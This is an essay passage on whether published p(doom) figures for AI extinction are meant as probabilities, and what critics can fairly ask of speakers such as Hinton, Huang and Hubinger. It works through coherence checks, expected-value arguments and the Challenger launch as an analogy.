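Grace and colleagues found that 196 of their 2,778 respondents, about 7%, gave probabilities that fell over time. These respondents in effect rated an event as less likely to have happened within 20 years than within 10, which breaks the inclusion rule. Saying that a milestone will become less likely to have been reached is not a way to express alarm or allegiance. The team treated the answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 also gave figures that added up to 100%, perhaps because they were dividing a total among the dates.

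Psychologists can produce much higher rates of incoherent judgments. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. Although they had no cause to promote, about 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

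Incoherence is therefore stronger evidence that a figure was given for effect when fewer sincere people would fail the same test. Suppose a critic initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a speaker gave a figure for effect, and that 60% of such speakers would fail. If only 7% of sincere speakers would fail, as on the simple test of dates, a failure raises that chance to 68%. If 40% of sincere speakers would fail, which is plausible for three figures given at different points in a long interview, a failure raises it only to 27%.

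The direction of the mismatch is a further clue. Someone who exaggerates to raise the alarm would probably give an overall p(doom) that is too *high* for her other figures. The hypothetical speaker's overall figure of 10% is too low, since her 50% and 40% multiply to 20%. She could have inflated the 40%, but more likely she never multiplied. Passing the tests also proves little, since a campaigner who picks her numbers for effect can check the arithmetic first. The speaker's reaction when a critic shows her the multiplication will be more informative than the mismatch, because someone who meant all three figures as credences will want to change one of them.

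## What can be criticised when a figure was not meant as a probability

A campaigner can answer the charge of incoherence by saying that her 40% was never a credence, but she still has some obligation to the people who heard the number and believed it.

### What a listener may assume

According to the commitment account of assertion, which goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce and which Robert Brandom later developed, a speaker who states something permits her listeners to rely on it and repeat it. She also takes on a duty to defend the statement if challenged, or else withdraw it. She has this duty whatever she was thinking when she spoke. If a man at a station tells a traveller that the last train leaves at eleven, and it left at ten, he still has to withdraw the statement, even if he only meant to be encouraging.

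Someone who says "AI frightens me" has very little to defend, but saying "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" invites listeners to treat survival as nine times as likely as extinction, compare the figure with other risks, and use it in calculations. On the commitment account, a speaker who gives that figure should be able to say why she chose 10% over 1% or 50%, or else admit that it was rough or take it back.

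How well she must defend the figure depends on what her listeners will do with it. Arvind Narayanan (not the podcast guest Prakash Narayanan) and Sayash Kapoor made this point in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology. A person who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give a reason, because others are free to decline the bet. But a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probabilities has to explain them to the public, and only the forecaster can give that explanation.

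Many listeners read more into a figure than the speaker claimed. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, tells readers that the people racing towards superintelligence "have already calculated the odds". Evan Hubinger introduced his figure with "I personally think", about as clear a disclaimer as a short post allows, so he is hardly to blame for readers who imagined a calculation. Still, a speaker who knows that people will quote her job title along with her number can say how she arrived at it.

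### When the figure misleads

A figure offered to express concern misleads when listeners take it for a credence and the speaker could have expected them to. A mother who shouts "ninety percent" to her son up a tree misleads nobody, because he knows how she talks, but she would mislead a doctor if she said the same thing over the telephone.

Some speakers who give a figure without meaning it as a probability still need listeners to take it as one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about an astrologer who predicted a lady's death so accurately that Louis XI of France decided to have him executed. Louis first asked the astrologer when he would die. He answered, "I will die just three days before Your Majesty," and was spared. He was not trying to predict anything, but his answer protected him only as long as the king thought it might be a real forecast. A campaigner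 who picks 40% because it sounds serious is in a similar position, since the number would not move anyone who knew how she had picked it.

Most cases are less deliberate than that. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead, although they think the effect is misleading. A critic can therefore call a figure misleading without calling the speaker a liar. Whether or not the speaker meant to mislead, she should correct the impression, ideally in front of the same audience.

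A speaker has to answer only for figures she gave. The Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed a 10% chance of extinction within ten years to Jacob Coxon, and *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributed "more than 10%" to him. The figure was Hubinger's. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade gave no probability, so a critic can't fairly ask him to defend 10%.

### Lists, surveys and family plans

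Once a figure is public, people use it as a probability. Shendruk's table of well-known people's p(doom)s gives more than 0% for Sam Altman, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, 10–30% for Elon Musk, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The table does not give the event, the period or what each speaker was doing in giving the figure. Altman's entry is consistent with any probability above zero, but the table lists it with Yudkowsky's as though the two men had answered the same question.

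Averages and medians make it even harder to tell which figures were meant as probabilities, because they leave out the individual answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. If everyone in the highest quarter had exaggerated and really thought the chance was below 1%, the median credence would be about 1% instead of 10%. There is no reason to believe that they all did this, and anonymous respondents gain little from exaggerating, but a reader cannot check this from the median.

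People also use the figures to plan their lives. In December 2026, Shapira, in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, asked two Hollywood producers for their p(doom)s and then discussed whether to have children when p(doom) is high. A couple deciding that question needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, and a number that only shows how upset somebody was doesn't help them.

### An argument that needs the 10%

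Expected-value arguments rely most heavily on the figures. Gowers gives one in favour of mathematicians working on AI safety. If they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he argues, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is 0.1% of the world's 8.3 billion people, so he must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If the mathematicians removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number would be 830,000.

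Suppose a campaigner argues for a treaty that would slow AI down. She says that the chance of extinction is 10% and that the treaty would halve it. She grants that the delay would also hold up new medicines, at a cost of 40 million lives. Her calculation, in millions of lives, is:

0.10 × 0.5 × 8,300 = 415

Because 415 million is about ten times 40 million, she concludes that governments should sign. A critic then points out that she has elsewhere given superintelligence only a 6% chance of arriving in the same period, and that she thinks no weaker AI could kill everyone, so her figures break the inclusion rule. She replies that the 10% was never meant as a probability and only expressed how serious the danger is.

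That reply deals with the incoherence but also removes the first number in her calculation, the one to be multiplied by 0.5 and 8.3 billion. If her credence is 5%, the treaty would save 207.5 million expected lives and her argument still holds. If it is 0.5%, the treaty would save about 21 million and lose 40 million, so by her own reasoning governments should refuse it. Her concern can't replace the missing number either. If it measures expected loss, it already includes how bad extinction would be, so multiplying it by 8.3 billion deaths would count the badness twice.

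The argument is easy to repair, because it needs much less than 10%. The treaty breaks even at a probability of just under 1%:

40 ÷ (0.5 × 8,300) ≈ 0.0096

She could say that she has no precise figure but is confident that the risk is above 2%. That would be consistent with her 6% timeline and enough for her argument, though she would have to defend it as a claim about probability. One of Hanania's readers similarly says that a 2% chance and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. Many arguments about AI need only a lower bound, and a speaker who knows this can give one without exaggerating.

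Her other premise, that the treaty would halve the risk, deserves as much attention. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that a policy argument needs an estimate of how much difference the policy would make, and p(doom) doesn't provide one. For example, if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure we would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be about 0%, but deflecting it would still be essential.

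### The shifting defence

The campaigner would behave worse if she gave the critic that reply on Monday and used the 415 million again on Tuesday. She would be using her figure as a probability to persuade people, then calling it an expression of concern when someone checked it. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of manoeuvre after the motte and bailey, a medieval castle whose occupants lived in a pleasant, exposed courtyard and retreated to a tower when attacked. A critic can object to the switching whatever the speaker's real credence is. The campaigner may change her mind about what the number meant, but if she withdraws it as a probability, she also has to withdraw the conclusions she drew from it.

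An exchange in autumn 2026 between Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, looks at first like an example of such a figure. Hinton's figure for human extinction by AI is 10% to 20% over the next few decades. Huang complained that Hinton's predictions had always been wrong and called this one "not grounded on science". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. He then argued that you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) gives more of the same interview, including Hinton's remarks that the number is meant to show the risk is serious and that nobody knows how serious it is.

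The bus argument needs a probability, because another person's strong feelings about buses don't give anyone a reason to refuse to board one. If Hinton meant his figure only as a way of expressing concern, he both withdrew the probability and relied on it within two sentences.

A better reading, though, is that "I'm not predicting" means "I'm not saying that it will happen", which anyone who gives 10% could say. Hinton's other remarks support this. In a BBC interview in September, he called a figure of 1% silly, while insisting that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Those statements are consistent if he is confident that the risk is well above 1% but unsure how far above. The Austrian site News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* also reports him as explaining that the figure means we will probably be fine if we do the right thing. That reassurance makes sense if the figure is a probability,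 since a 10% to 20% probability of extinction leaves 80% to 90% for survival. The mother's "ninety percent" was an exclamation of alarm, and did not tell her son that he had a 10% chance of keeping his arm intact.

Hinton seems to have a rough credence that he states partly as a warning. A critic can treat it as a probability and check it against his other figures. The 10% within a decade that he accepted in the BBC interview is compatible with his 10% to 20% over a longer period, but if the longer-term figure is 10%, all the risk falls in the first ten years.

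### Figures near zero

In September 2026 Huang told CBS News there was a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that his earlier position was narrower. He had called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science, which is a claim about evidence, and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He now also said the industry should go as fast as it can.

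Huang's 0% should be treated like the campaigner's 10%. If it is a credence of exactly zero, no evidence could ever raise it, and it is hard to believe that he means that. He may have rounded down a probability below 0.5%, which is a respectable view. Harford describes AIRO, a project co-run by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population by 2030 below 0.5%. But a 0.5% chance of AI killing all 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 41.5 million lives, and a listener who heard "zero" would think there was no risk to weigh against going as fast as possible.

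Or he may have meant "stop frightening people" by the 0%. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) reports his complaint that doom predictions "are hurtful", and Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether frightening the public served any useful purpose. That is a fair subject for debate, but a hurtful prediction can still be correct. If the 0% expressed irritation, it can't support a policy, and neither can a figure that expresses alarm.

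Huang said that a figure isn't scientific just because a scientist gives it, and the same is true of figures from chief executives. He does have some support for a very low figure, since he chose a short period and the world has lasted a long time. Hinton's figure covers decades, so the two men may disagree less about the next four years than the headlines suggest. Hinton told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can calculate such risks, but that is an equally good reason not to be confident in 10%.

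### Feelings dressed up as numbers

Journalists spent much of the autumn asking where the figures come from. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that combining experts' hunches only produces a single baseless number. In September, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagined communities of engineers introducing themselves by their estimates ("I'm an under 10% guy"), with someone choosing 27% to stand out. A CNN article carried by Scripps News noted that the numbers sounded precise, but found little detail about the mechanism. Harford wondered in October whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates was a good way to start a serious conversation. By December, L'Express had reported figures of 0.1%, 10% and even 100%, and was asking how anyone could calculate them.

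Two people in the CNN article suggested standards. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, said that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. That standard is too strict for a probability. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will not refute Hubinger's 10%, just as a dry day does not refute a 10% chance of rain. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that hand-waving was fine in a casual conversation but that policy needs a chain of physical evidence. His standard resembles the commitment account, in that a speaker must defend a claim more fully when others will do more because of it.

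Narayanan and Kapoor give the most careful version of the complaint. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. She can use the frequency of similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She can reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the many small asteroids they have observed to estimate the risk from large ones, but no theory of that quality exists for AI. Or she can rely on her own judgement, but they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

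A forecaster who gives a very low probability can't rely on her record to defend it. In one thought experiment, a forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a rival knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The first forecaster is more accurate, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show this on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score. The two differ only on the one event in a hundred whose probability is below 1%, and even there their penalties are almost equal. Figures that are too low are much easier to catch. Someone who gives a probability of one in a million to events that really have a 1% chance will probably see one of them happen within 300 forecasts. A forecaster who is unsure therefore does better to give the higher end of her range.

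They think other pressures also push the figures up. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among those concerned with AI safety, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment to the cause. As a result, they say, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

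Narayanan and Kapoor can be criticised for discussing only upward bias. People who work for AI companies have reasons to play the risk down, and a forecaster whose score will matter only if she survives does best by naming 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may also underestimate, but say that the burden of proof is on those who want to use high figures to restrict what people may do. This is a reasonable rule for someone proposing a ban. It doesn't show that the risk is small, though, or support their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and why governments should want policies that help even if the risk is negligible and not also policies that help if it is high.

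Another reply is that replacing the figure with words would be no improvement. Someone who says "I'm worried" might put the risk at 1% or at 90%. Tetlock began asking for numbers and deadlines because experts who said something "may soon" happen could never be proved wrong. If Hubinger had written only that he was worried, nobody could have asked him about the 10% or the ten years.

I think the difference is that a percentage can be as vague as a phrase like "worried" but looks more precise, so people may use it in calculations, such as multiplying it by the world's population of 8.3 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk for being blunt without using numbers, although they reject what it says. A speaker who wants to be checkable without seeming precise can give a range, such as 2% to 30%, and say that it is a guess.

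### How much a warning has to show

Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, thinks critics often ask for too much. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. His example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Six months before the January 1986 launch, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours against it. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

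Managers who treat a target as though it were the actual risk mislead people just as badly as a campaigner who gives an inflated figure of 40%. Price reports that NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman consulted for the official inquiry estimated about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose only one. The programme lost two in 135 flights.

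Price infers that people who dismiss a warning of catastrophe carry the heavier burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who issue the warning and want restrictions. Both can be right, because listening to a warning takes little effort, while restricting a technology may mean giving up a lot. A modest warning should have been enough to postpone *Challenger* until a warmer day, since little would have been sacrificed, but a halt to AI development would sacrifice a lot, so the case for it needs more than a warning that deserves an answer.

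In Price's account, Boisjoly's warning contained no percentage. It deserved an answer because he knew the seals and could explain how cold would make them fail. By that standard, whether an alarming figure deserves attention depends on what supports it, such as the speaker's knowledge and an account of how the disaster could happen. The number itself adds something only if the speaker is prepared to defend it.

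One part of Price's argument, however, relies on the figures being probabilities. He considers the objection that, if tiny probabilities count, anyone could stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. He answers partly that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those people were only voicing concern, they claimed no probabilities, and he would have to rely on the rest of his answer, that we should listen to the experts who raise the alarm.

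### What a fair critic should say

A critic should question the hypothetical speaker who gave 50%, 40% and 10% before accusing them, for example by asking, "When you said 10%, did you mean you think it's about one chance in ten?"

If she says yes, he can show her the multiplication and ask which of the three figures she wants to change. If she says the 10% was conditional on governments acting, he should ask exactly what the condition is and redo the calculation. If she says she only wanted people to take the danger seriously, he should drop the word "incoherent". He can instead ask whether her audience knew that was her aim, whether she will tell the organisers who put 10% on the poster, and which of her arguments still work without the figure. He can also ask how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. She may say she has no idea, which is a respectable answer as long as she stops giving a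 number.

Whether or not the speaker says she meant her figure as a probability, a critic can ask what it rests on, and he should ask the same of a speaker who says 0%. If neither speaker is available to reply, he can write that the figure conflicts with her timeline if it is a probability, and that nobody should multiply it by anything if it isn't. If she has described a way in which AI might kill people, he still has to say what is wrong with that description. A mistake in her percentages doesn't answer it, just as a mistake in Boisjoly's arithmetic would not have been a reason to launch Challenger.
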